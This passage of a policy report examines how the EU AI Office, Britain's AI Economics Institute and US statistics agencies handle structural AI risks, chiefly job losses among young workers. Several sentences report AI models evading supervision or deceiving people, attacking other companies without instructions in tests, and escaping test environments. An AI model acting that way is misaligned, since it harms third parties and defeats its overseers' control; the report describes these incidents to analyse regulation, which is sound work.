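- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

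Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control are also central to AISI's work. Manipulation is a broader concern, since a domestic political party could use AI to distort an election with no hostile state or criminal involved.

Signatories must also draw up their own list of other possible risks. The Code gives examples, including risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, as well as risks from "concentration of power". Signatories must consider these examples but can decide that none is a systemic risk of their model.

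The four structural effects have the following places in the final text. The middle column gives the nearest wording in earlier drafts.

| Effect | Earlier drafts | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Labour displacement | "Economic stability", to be considered | Not named; the nearest example is "economic security" |
| Epistemic dependence | "Oversimplification of knowledge", as a form of manipulation; later "human agency", to be considered | Not named; manipulation is compulsory but requires strategic distortion |
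| Power concentration | Not named in the second draft | Named as an example to consider |
| Gradual loss of oversight | "Loss of human oversight", compulsory but mainly about autonomous models | Not named; "level of human oversight" is only a possible source of other risks |

The first draft, as summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, listed the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" beside election interference. The knowledge risk is close to epistemic dependence, because it can arise when everyone consults the same few chatbots, without anyone trying to deceive them. The final definition of manipulation would not cover it.

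The second draft used "loss of human oversight" mostly for risks such as models that evade supervision or deceive people, and AI that speeds up AI research, rather than for the gradual loss of oversight that the phrase suggests. Replacing it with "loss of control" therefore made the label more accurate and removed little. The Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems in a separate duty, which lawmakers have postponed.

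The second draft also mentioned failures that could follow if a whole system relied on a few models. The final list of examples keeps critical infrastructure but omits the point about shared reliance, which was one of the clearest descriptions of a structural risk in any draft.

Discrimination moved from the compulsory risks in the second draft to the optional ones in the third. The drafters argued that other parts of the AI Act, data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act dealt better with such risks. CDT replied that each of these laws has gaps. For example, the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers run neither. This gap has since narrowed for ChatGPT, which the Commission said in April 2026 should count as a large search engine under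 the Digital Services Act, according to CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*.

### How a structural risk can drop off a company's list

Under the Code, a company about to release a model that can do most of a trainee lawyer's work would first list possible risks, and the term "economic security" should prompt it to consider jobs. It would then check each risk against essential characteristics that repeat the Act's definition of systemic risk.

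If older models could already do the same work, the company could conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. If the new model is the first that law firms would trust with the work, the company has a stronger case for keeping the risk. The company makes this judgement itself, though the AI Office can ask for its reasons.

If the company keeps the risk, it must write a scenario, such as law firms halving their intake of trainees within three years, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also decide what level of risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the company has to define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. It can use other criteria for job losses if tiers don't suit them, but the Code doesn't specify how many lost traineeships would be too many.

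The Code also suggests ways to gather better evidence, including surveys, interviews with ordinary people, regular talks with affected groups, and analysis of usage records that protects privacy. Signatories must monitor a model's effects after release and tell the AI Office how people have used it. These methods could reveal growing dependence, for instance if users stopped asking a chatbot to explain its answers. But a company has little reason to look for dependence if it has already dropped it from its list.

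Outsiders can bring a risk back to the companies' attention. When signatories compile their lists, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel published a study of overreliance on chatbots, signatories would have to consider it. The same applies to findings from the international network of AI safety institutes if the AI Office endorses the network for this purpose, so AISI's research on overreliance could in principle affect what companies assess in Europe.

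### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the meantime the office depended on companies' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. AISI, which has no law to enforce, had already tested Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

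Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can issue binding requests for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation that came into force on 10 August sets out how providers must give access. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

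The scientific panel, which has 60 members, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". After an alert, the Commission may classify a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Because impact can be enough, a widely used model might qualify without being the most capable. The panel can also warn that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. But an alert has to concern a particular model, so the panel could not use one to report that graduate recruitment is falling across Europe because of AI in general.

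Companies that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about that model's provider. A trade union worried about recruitment could not use that procedure.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first binding requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

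Mondaq describes two sets of questions. The first, on safety and security, covered how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how independent evaluators test the models, and how the companies monitor them after release. The second, on compliance with copyright rules, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Some press reports merged the two sets, so it isn't clear how many companies received the safety questions.

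OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received the Commission's requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies without instructions during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview that the Commission had not contacted every developer about safety because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to a summary in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law.

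None of the published accounts mentions a question about employment, dependence on AI, market power or the quality of human checking. The questions on monitoring after release come closest, since a full answer might include evidence of how people use a model.

### Whether enforcement is narrowing to security

One explanation for these early choices is that officials narrow a broad law to security once they have to enforce it. Virkkunen's remarks support this. She said the risks are currently mainly in cybersecurity, and named biological weapons and terrorists as future dangers. The drafters had also made assessing the risk of discrimination optional by March 2025, more than a year before the hacking incidents. In July 2026, before the best-known incidents became public, the Commission presented an AI cybersecurity plan. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*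 (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it as mostly recommendations.

The other explanation is that the requests reflect a summer of security incidents. The Commission linked the requests to models that had escaped their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A regulator with new powers would be expected to ask about those incidents first. The July plan doesn't rule out this explanation, because Mythos had already caused alarm about cyberattacks in the spring.

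Neither explanation accounts for the copyright requests, which were half of the office's first enforcement effort and had nothing to do with hacking. The final Code names concentration of power, which the second draft did not, so the Code did not simply narrow as it was drafted.

A better explanation may be that the AI Office began with duties it can check one company at a time. It can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, and the company can describe how it guards a model against theft. An official would find it much harder to judge whether a company has thought properly about economic security. If this is right, structural risks will remain a low priority for the office even after the hacks are forgotten.

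One round of requests is too little evidence to settle the question. It would be more telling if the office asked a signatory to show how it considered concentration of power or economic security when it compiled its list. The Code already commits signatories to considering them, and the office could ask without new powers.

### One company and one model at a time

The design of the law would limit how well the AI Office could address structural risks, even if the Office cared deeply about them. Each provider has to assess the risks from its own model, but structural effects come from many models together.

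Suppose that AI reduces graduate hiring across the EU by 10%, and that five providers each supply a fifth of the market. Each provider could attribute only about two percentage points of the fall to its own model. If the Commission withdrew one model, most employers would switch to one of the other four and hiring would barely recover, so each provider could truthfully report that its own model makes little difference.

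The Code's shortcuts make sense for misuse but can worsen this problem. A signatory doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. If a new model gives users no more information about viruses than existing ones do, it probably adds little biological danger. But a tenth chatbot that is only as good as the other nine can still deepen a country's dependence on chatbots, especially if it is free or comes with every new phone.

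To assess the risk of concentrated power, a company has to judge whether its own commercial success endangers society, even though its investors want that success. A regulator or competition authority is better placed to make this judgement.

The AI Office could partly overcome the limit by combining what it receives. Signatories send it their risk frameworks and a report on each model, including how people use the model. The office can therefore compare companies in a way no single provider can, though the Code's safety chapter does not require it to.

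### How far the AI Office owns the structural risks

The AI Office's remit partly covers the four effects. The Act's reference to society as a whole is broad enough to include all of them, but each must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. Power concentration is most clearly covered because the Code names it. Job losses probably qualify as a matter of economic security. Epistemic dependence and the gradual loss of oversight are covered only if the general wording is read broadly.

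The office has stronger legal access to data than AISI, which relies on voluntary cooperation. But it can demand only what it needs to check that a company complies with the Act. Its information comes from AI companies, which know a lot about how people use their models but much less about whether a hospital's doctors could still manage without AI. To measure that dependence, or to track hiring, the office would need data from employers, schools and public services.

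The office is also short of staff. Virkkunen said before the new powers took effect that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The chairs of the Code had asked for 100 in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also warned in July 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the office. They proposed a foresight unit of technical experts. Such a unit could also watch for slow social effects, but it would need economists and social scientists.

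The reporting duties apply mainly to companies. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but a gradual decline in skill or competition is unlikely to cause one. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Neither Article 55 nor the Code's safety chapter requires the office to tell the public what it learns about any of the four effects.

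The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its findings reach people with the power to act. This gives it much stronger ownership of the risk from a dangerous model than AISI has, because the Commission can take the model off the market. Fines and recalls are far less useful against a fall in hiring that several lawful products have caused together. The Commission could respond by proposing changes to employment or competition law, but the Code provides no procedure for passing such a finding to the departments that would draft those changes.

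## Job losses in Britain: the AI Economics Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) treats labour displacement as a secondary concern, but since June 2026 Britain has had a separate body to study it. The AI Economics Institute (AIEI) is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has a clear remit, a Nobel laureate as chair and direct access to ministers, but its founding documents give it no power to make companies hand over data and no duty to publish its findings.

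### How the institute came about

The idea came from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation outside government. In January 2025, the final report of its Pissarides Review into work and wellbeing found that the pace of technological change at work varies hugely and can be hidden, and recommended a dedicated unit to work on it across departments. A year later the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit. According to IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026), the unit was to monitor AI's effects on the economy and the labour market so it could advise ministers on when to introduce new policies.

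In March 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced an AI economics institute in her Mais Lecture, an annual speech at a London business school. She told Parliament that it would "work with the future of work unit" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the lecture she also said she wanted Britain to have the fastest take-up of AI in the G7 group of rich countries, as LBC's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to ‘come to the UK’* reported.

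The institute absorbed the unit and its work programme when it opened on 8 June. In its launch paper, the AI Economics Institute (2026) says it follows the model of AISI, with a small team of civil servants and outside specialists inside government. Its chair is Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and a director and a chief economist are to support him.

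It makes sense that ministers chose a separate institute rather than broadening AISI's remit, because the work needs labour economists and tax records more than it needs people who can break a chatbot's safeguards. The two bodies still have a reason to cooperate, since AISI's tests can help economists judge which tasks AI may soon be able to do.

### What the institute is meant to find out

AIEI's two functions are to collect and analyse evidence on how AI is affecting the British economy, and to build models and scenarios of how AI might affect it in future.

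In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) points out that most current estimates rely on "occupational exposure", a measure of how many of a job's tasks AI might be able to perform. A translator's job may be highly exposed, but an economist can't infer from that whether translation agencies will dismiss staff, pay them less or take on more work. To find out, the institute needs to know which firms use AI and how deeply they have built it into their work.

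Its priority questions for this research include:

- how quickly firms, sectors and regions are adopting AI, and why the pace differs
- whether AI raises productivity, and who gets the gains
- how AI changes workers' tasks and wages, and how easily they move to other jobs
- how these effects differ by education, occupation, income, region and demographic group
- how AI changes the division of income between workers and the owners of capital

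The institute will also study market concentration and trade. Labour displacement therefore clearly falls within its remit, even when it happens without redundancies. The question about demographic groups also gives it a reason to study young people separately.

The modelling is harder, because small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Suppose AI lets each paralegal review twice as many contracts. If clients order the same number as before, law firms need half as many paralegals. If lower prices lead clients to order 50% more, the firms need 75% as many (1.5 divided by 2). If orders triple, they need 50% more. Economists call this change in orders the demand response. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace people with AI when AI becomes cheaper.

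The AI Economics Institute says existing models rely on untested assumptions of this kind. It plans to work with AISI, the Bank of England and the Government Office for Science to vary these assumptions and see which conclusions still hold. The scenarios will cover prices and the public finances as well as jobs.

### The data it wants to link

Several organisations each hold only part of the information AIEI needs. An AI company knows what people ask its model to do but not whether their employer has stopped hiring. The tax authority, HMRC, knows whom each employer pays but not what software they use.

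| Data | What it could contribute | How AIEI expects to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and payroll records | Who works for each employer, and for how much | AIEI will explore with HMRC what it can use |
| Business register and official surveys | Each firm's size and industry | AIEI will explore with the Office for National Statistics (ONS) what it can use |
| Companies' own data | How they use AI and how they are changing jobs | A voluntary agreement |
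| LinkedIn data | Changes in skills and recruitment | A partnership that the Future of Work Unit had already made |
| AI developers' usage data | Who uses AI, and for which tasks | A joint statement with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |

Johnson regards the linked dataset as the "holy grail" of economic analysis, according to *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*, the news aggregator Head Topics' account of an interview with him. But in the launch paper, AIEI commits only to explore what HMRC and the ONS could make available, so access even to government data was not guaranteed when the institute opened.

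The companies that have agreed to share data are not typical of British employers. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* lists 33 names. Most are large companies, such as BT, HSBC and Rolls-Royce, and many sell software. Two are business associations, which may be the closest the list comes to representing small firms. Companies that are proud of how they treat their staff may also be more willing to sign up than those that have quietly stopped recruiting.

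### What linked data could show about junior hiring

Suppose the institute wants to know whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people. The simplest method is to survey the firms, but a manager may not know the answer. If a firm gives some routine work to software and then doesn't replace two trainees who leave, nobody may have decided to cut jobs because of AI.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has raised this problem himself. He warned that official figures may understate AI's effect because companies don't explicitly attribute their hiring decisions to it (Koopman, 2026, *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses*). One technology company had told him it was recruiting fewer people because it had automated some tasks.

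With linked data, nobody has to ask managers for the reason. Researchers could proceed in three steps:

1. Use data from AI developers or employers to find out which firms started using AI, and when.
2. Use the business register to match each of them with a firm of similar size in the same industry that did not.
3. Use payroll records to count how many people under 25 each firm took on before and after that date.

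Suppose, using invented figures, that the adopting firms hired 1,000 young people in the year before they adopted AI and 700 in the year after. Over the same period, the matched firms hired 1,000 and then 900. Junior hiring fell by 30% in the first group and 10% in the second. The 10% fall probably reflects the general state of the economy, which leaves 20 percentage points that AI might explain. Economists call this method "difference-in-differences". It is more convincing if hiring in the two groups had moved together in earlier years.

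Researchers could then check whether the adopting firms also hired fewer people over 30. If those firms did, they may simply have been in trouble. Unlike a survey of employers, payroll records could also show whether young people in the same area found work elsewhere and what it paid.

The method has weaknesses. Firms choose when to adopt AI, and some may adopt it because they already plan to shrink. Staff at firms counted as non-adopters may use free chatbots on their own accounts. Age is only a rough guide to seniority, although LinkedIn's data on job titles could help.

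AI can also destroy jobs at firms that don't use it. Koopman reports that the newspaper group Reach planned to cut 220 editorial jobs in September 2026 as it lost traffic from search engines, partly because AI-generated answers remove the need to click through to an article. A study that counted a publisher like Reach as a non-adopter would underestimate the harm from AI. The same problem of interference limits uplift studies, and linking more records does not remove it. The institute would need its economy-wide models to estimate these indirect losses.

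### Whether it can demand data or must publish

Evidence on what happens to jobs comes from tax and payroll returns, which firms must file by law, but evidence on which firms use AI depends on firms volunteering it. Neither of AIEI's founding documents mentions a power to compel disclosure, so an employer that has cut its graduate intake sharply can decline to take part. If many such employers decline, the institute will underestimate job losses from AI.

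The AI developers' data is a particular concern because the first step of a study like the one above requires it. Developers already publish some usage statistics, but according to Head Topics these are usually aggregated and leave out business accounts. In the joint statement, the four companies promise to share "insights about AI use and adoption", including by building on what they already publish. This promise doesn't oblige them to name the businesses that use their products. Johnson has said the AI companies have not refused any of his requests so far. A request for records on individual business customers would be harder to grant, since those customers may regard the information as confidential.

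AIEI thus partly meets the standard on data. It is more likely than AISI to see what is happening to jobs across the country, but it too relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily.

The AI Economics Institute does not meet the standard on reporting. It plans to "publish selected analysis externally where it supports open debate", which lets it decide what the public sees. It also plans regular indicators and dashboards on AI's economic effects, but describes these as a service for government departments.

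The institute's launch documents set out plans but contain no findings of its own about British jobs. In late November, the minister Andrew Western answered a question from Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, about how the Department for Work and Pensions was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. In his reply, published in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), he said the government was "actively monitoring" AI's impact. He cited AIEI's new funding, an AI Taskforce and several training schemes, but no AIEI results and no figures for either type of job. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that AIEI had no relevant results, since he would have had good reason to cite them.

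Western's answer also shows that the employment department cites AIEI when MPs ask who is monitoring AI's effect on jobs. Ministers do not name a British body as readily for any of the other structural effects.

### The money

The government announced new money for both institutes in October 2026, ahead of the Budget. AIEI gets "an additional £23 million over the next three years", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In the same announcement, HM Treasury promises £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry, but it doesn't explain how the two figures are related. Spread evenly, £23 million is about £7.7 million a year, so the £10 million may include a little over £2 million a year that the institute already had.

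AISI gets an additional £120 million, but the Treasury doesn't give a period for it, so it can't be compared directly with AIEI's £23 million. In its spending plans, DSIT (2025) had already allotted AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which is six times AIEI's £10 million a year. If the new £120 million also covers three years, AISI's budget would rise to £100 million a year, ten times AIEI's. If it covers four years, AISI's budget would rise to £90 million a year.

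The size of this gap alone doesn't show that the government neglects job losses. Testing advanced models requires expensive computing and scarce technical staff, while much of the data on jobs already exists. AIEI's £10 million a year (about $13.4 million) is also a third more than the American testing institute's entire budget of $10 million. That should pay for a capable team of economists, although the government has not said how many people AIEI will employ.

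The Budget package is still weighted heavily towards security. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, puts AI security funding at more than £415 million, about 18 times AIEI's £23 million. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* likewise describes the package as largely a defence against health and security threats. These totals are only a rough guide to priorities, because they may cover different periods and because the security money pays for action, such as a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, while AIEI's money pays for research. Any large response to job losses would come out of other budgets, such as those for benefits and training.

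### What is known about British jobs

At an event during the Labour Party's conference in September 2026, Narayan said there was no evidence yet that AI had caused an overall fall in British employment. He also warned that AI's effect on jobs could still be unprecedented, Koopman reported.

The national figures are consistent with his statement but don't prove it. Koopman gives an unemployment rate of 4.9% for the three months to July, up 0.2 percentage points on a year earlier. The number of payroll employees fell by 101,000 over the year, and early estimates suggested a further fall of 26,000 in August. Britain has around 30 million such employees, so the annual fall is about 0.3%. AI could have contributed to it, but so could weak demand or higher employment costs, and the totals don't separate their effects.

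Measuring harm only by a fall in total employment can also miss some of it. If firms hired 50,000 fewer graduates and 50,000 more experienced engineers, total employment would not change, but starting a career would be much harder.

Mint's *AI job losses may kill income tax in five years* cites a finding by the jobs site Adzuna that adverts for entry-level roles had fallen 35% since November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of AI's effect, because British employers were advertising unusually many jobs in 2022 as they recovered from the pandemic, so a fall was likely anyway. Johnson expects AI to replace many people who do routine work. In Wong's (2026) interview, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*, he included white-collar workers at the start of their careers, but stressed that it was too early to be sure.

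Narayan is planning before the evidence is certain. He told the same conference event that one of his top priorities was a contingency plan for severe disruption to the jobs market, which could include changes to labour policy and regulation. This matters to the question of who is responsible for the risk, because if AIEI found that AI was sharply reducing graduate recruitment, a minister who attends cabinet would already be working on a response.

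However, the plan will need a threshold, such as a given fall in junior hiring, at which ministers would have to act or explain why they had not. Neither of AIEI's founding documents sets one, even though AIEI has inherited the Future of Work Unit's original purpose of advising on when new policies should start. Without a threshold, the government could keep waiting for better evidence while job losses grew.

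### An institute inside a government that wants more AI

AIEI belongs to a government committed to spreading AI as fast as it can. Ministers launched the institute at an "AI Adoption Summit", where they also promised more than £200 million to help companies and workers use the technology. Before Johnson became its chair, the government had appointed him an AI ambassador, a "standard bearer" with businesses and public services, as BusinessCloud reported. The institute also bases its research agenda partly on the government's policy priorities. Critics could reasonably doubt that such a body will look for evidence that AI adoption is causing job losses, or publish it promptly if it finds any.

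However, AIEI does not set policy, so its influence depends on the people who do, and few of them have more power than the chancellor. Tax changes, wage subsidies and large retraining schemes all need the Treasury's support. A university department could publish freely, but it would have less chance of changing a Budget and would probably find it harder to link tax records.

The Treasury also has its own reasons to want the truth about jobs. Narayan has argued that the speed of AI adoption will be the biggest influence on the public finances, which gives the Treasury a motive to promote adoption. But income tax and National Insurance, a payroll contribution, supply 42% of government revenue, according to Mint. If AI replaced a large number of workers, the Treasury would lose income while more people claimed benefits, so the chancellor would need to know about the job losses even if the public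 were not told.

Johnson's public warning about early-career workers suggests that he, at least, is willing to say unwelcome things. The institute has also survived a change of chancellor. John Healey, who had replaced Reeves by October, gave it more money. The government also plans to open it to cooperation with other G7 countries, according to its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Foreign partners could make it harder to suppress a result.

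AIEI's place in the Treasury seems to be more of a strength than a weakness. The problem is that the institute can choose what to publish. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which prepares the official economic forecasts for each Budget, also works closely with the Treasury, but it has a legal duty to publish those forecasts. AIEI has no such duty, so it could tell the chancellor that AI was shutting graduates out of work without ever making the finding public.

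## Job losses in the United States: statistics agencies and the Labor Department

Publication is less of a problem in the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Department of Labor, must by law publish employment figures every month. But no federal body yet reports regularly on how AI affects those figures. The Census Bureau measures which firms use AI, BLS measures employment, and the Department of Labor has promised a research hub to combine public and private data. The testing institute CAISI, whose remit excludes employment, plays no part in this work.

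The headline figures show no crisis. Unemployment fell to 4.1% in October 2026 and the economy added 165,000 jobs, according to a statement by Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling (Department of Labor, 2026). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported in October that economists see no major displacement of workers by AI so far. But the agencies may not notice a narrower effect, such as firms ceasing to recruit graduates.

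### What the agencies measure

The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, surveys businesses every two weeks and since 2023 has asked whether they recently used AI. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, so a builder who used a chatbot to write invoices could reasonably have answered no. The bureau then widened the question to AI used in any business function, and the share of firms that said yes jumped from about a tenth to nearly a fifth. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so joining the old series to the new one overstates how much AI use grew at that point.

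The question also doesn't distinguish light use from heavy use. A bakery that drafts one advert with ChatGPT counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department.

BLS runs three relevant surveys, but each lacks something that a study of AI and junior hiring would need. In the household survey, interviewers ask people about their own work, and BLS calculates the unemployment rate from the answers. In the payroll survey, employers report how many people they pay. In the occupational survey, employers report how many people do each kind of job.

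| Survey | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | Whether a firm uses AI | How heavily the firm uses it, and whom it would otherwise have hired |
| BLS household survey | Who has work, with their age, education and occupation | Whether their employer uses AI |
| BLS payroll survey | Jobs, hours and pay in each industry | Workers' ages and occupations |
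| BLS occupational survey | Jobs and wages in each occupation | Workers' ages, and fast changes, because each estimate pools three years of responses |

The government could fill some of these gaps from records it already holds. Employers file quarterly wage records for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau combines these with its own files on businesses and workers' ages. If the bureau linked these records to the answers about AI, it could compare junior hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at similar firms that don't. Most states don't record occupations in their wage files, so the bureau would have to use age as a proxy for seniority. The AI Economics Institute (AIEI) hopes to make a similar study possible in Britain.

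### Why displacement is hard to find in these figures

An insurer that normally hires 200 trainees each summer to handle claims might advertise only 120 posts this year because software deals with the simple claims. BLS's survey of vacancies would count those 120 posts but not the 80 the insurer no longer offers. The layoff figures would not change, because the insurer dismisses nobody. If the 80 people who would have got those jobs found work in shops, the unemployment rate would not change either. An economist could detect the loss only by estimating how many trainees the insurer would have hired without the software.

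That estimate is difficult to make because much else has changed. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Technology companies had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap, so they would probably have cut back on junior programmers even without ChatGPT.

These causes are mixed in the "information" sector, which includes software publishing, film and telecommunications. Richter (2026) pointed out in *Where Are the Jobs?*, on his finance blog, that employment in the sector has fallen to its 2015 level. He blames both AI and the correction of over-hiring during the pandemic. Some of the jobs may have moved to other sectors rather than been lost, because BLS classifies a job by the main activity of the workplace. A programmer who leaves a software publisher for a bank is then counted in finance. Professional and business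 services, which also include many technology jobs, gained 269,000 jobs in the year to October, even though some government contractors in that sector had lost federal work.

Official data can also struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns. If BLS is slow to recognise a new occupation, economists may see the jobs that AI destroys before those it creates. AI can also change work without changing the number of jobs. Experts told Roll Call (*Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026) that the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work rather than mass unemployment.

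The surveys have become less precise because fewer people and firms respond to them, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). BLS can still estimate total employment fairly well from a shrinking sample, but it may have too few responses from small groups, such as 23-year-old paralegals, to tell a real fall in employment from chance.

### The dispute over young workers

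The best-known evidence of harm comes from private payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford University, use data from ADP, which runs payroll for a large share of American employers. The records show each worker's age, job and employer together, which no BLS survey does. The economists rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then follow employment in each age group from late 2022.

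In August 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. They found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, reports a gap of 19% for young workers.

The 19% gap compares employment of young people in exposed and less exposed occupations, so it is not the share who lost their jobs. If employment of young people in the less exposed occupations had risen from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put employment in the exposed occupations at about 89 (110 multiplied by 0.81). About half of the difference would then come from growth in the less exposed occupations. Employment can also fall without any dismissals, since people leave the group when they turn 26 and firms can hire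 fewer to replace them.

The economists compare workers within the same firm, so if a company cuts jobs of every kind because its sales are falling, they don't count the cuts as an effect of AI. This removes much of the effect of interest rates from the comparison, but it doesn't remove causes that affect only junior staff in desk jobs.

Lambert and Schindler propose remote work as a cause of that kind. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on a computer, so people can do most of them from home. Juniors learn a great deal by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a manager whose team works from home may prefer to hire someone who needs no training. The firm would then employ fewer young people in the same occupations that AI affects, and comparing workers within the firm would not reveal whether AI or remote work was responsible.

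Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had tested the remote-work explanation in their first version by looking at occupations that people can't easily do from home, and the gap was still there. That counts against remote work as the whole explanation. But exposure to AI and exposure to remote work overlap so much that few jobs are left for such a test, and those are rather unusual. Remote work also spread in 2020, well before the gap opened, although firms may have taken a few years to notice that their remote juniors were learning slowly. AI and remote work probably both contribute, but nobody has yet shown convincingly how much of the 19% each explains.

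In September 2026 Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. This finding and the Stanford study can both be right, because the unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A law graduate who works in a café counts as employed, and one who returns to university may not be in the labour force.

A rough calculation shows how small the effect on unemployment could be. If a quarter of young graduates would normally work in highly exposed occupations, and employment there falls by 19%, about 5% of all young graduates would need to do something else. If four in five of them took other work or went back to studying, graduate unemployment would rise by only one percentage point. The household survey reaches too few recent graduates for BLS to reliably detect a rise that small from month to month.

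Wu's result is therefore good evidence against mass graduate unemployment but weak evidence against a loss of good first jobs. The Stanford study is good evidence that junior employment in AI-exposed jobs has weakened, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. It also relies on records from ADP, a private company that could stop sharing them.

### Asking employers to say when AI is the reason

Employers already give public reasons for many job cuts, and the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the announced cuts and the reasons. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that companies had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. The companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms.

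These numbers show a change in what companies announce, which isn't the same as a change in AI's effect on jobs. One chief executive may prefer to tell investors about automation rather than weak sales, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The cuts that companies attribute to AI are also less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges for the year, since American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

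Some states have started to require employers to disclose whether automation contributed to layoffs. Large employers must already give advance notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 New York added a question about automation to its notice form. According to press reports, no employer answered yes in the first months. AI may have caused no mass layoffs in New York, but employers also have little to gain by answering yes. Giella counted three states with disclosure rules by December 2026.

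California's new law, Senate Bill 951, is more demanding. National Law Review's *California Expands Cal-WARN Notice Requirements for AI-Related Workforce Reductions* sets out how it will work from 1 January 2027:

- It applies to workplaces with at least 75 employees, generally when they lay off 50 or more people within 30 days.
- If AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must say so at the top of the notice.
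- The employer must also give the number of jobs lost to automation, the occupations and locations affected, the tasks it will automate and the type of system it will use.
- California's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of the notices, with statewide totals every quarter.

Neither the insurer that hired 80 fewer trainees nor a firm that laid off 40 people would have to report anything. California's legislators seem to have noticed that hiring cuts would go unreported, because they also told the department to report by 1 January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, industries and occupations across the state. The department may recommend that employers give notice when they stop hiring because of AI.

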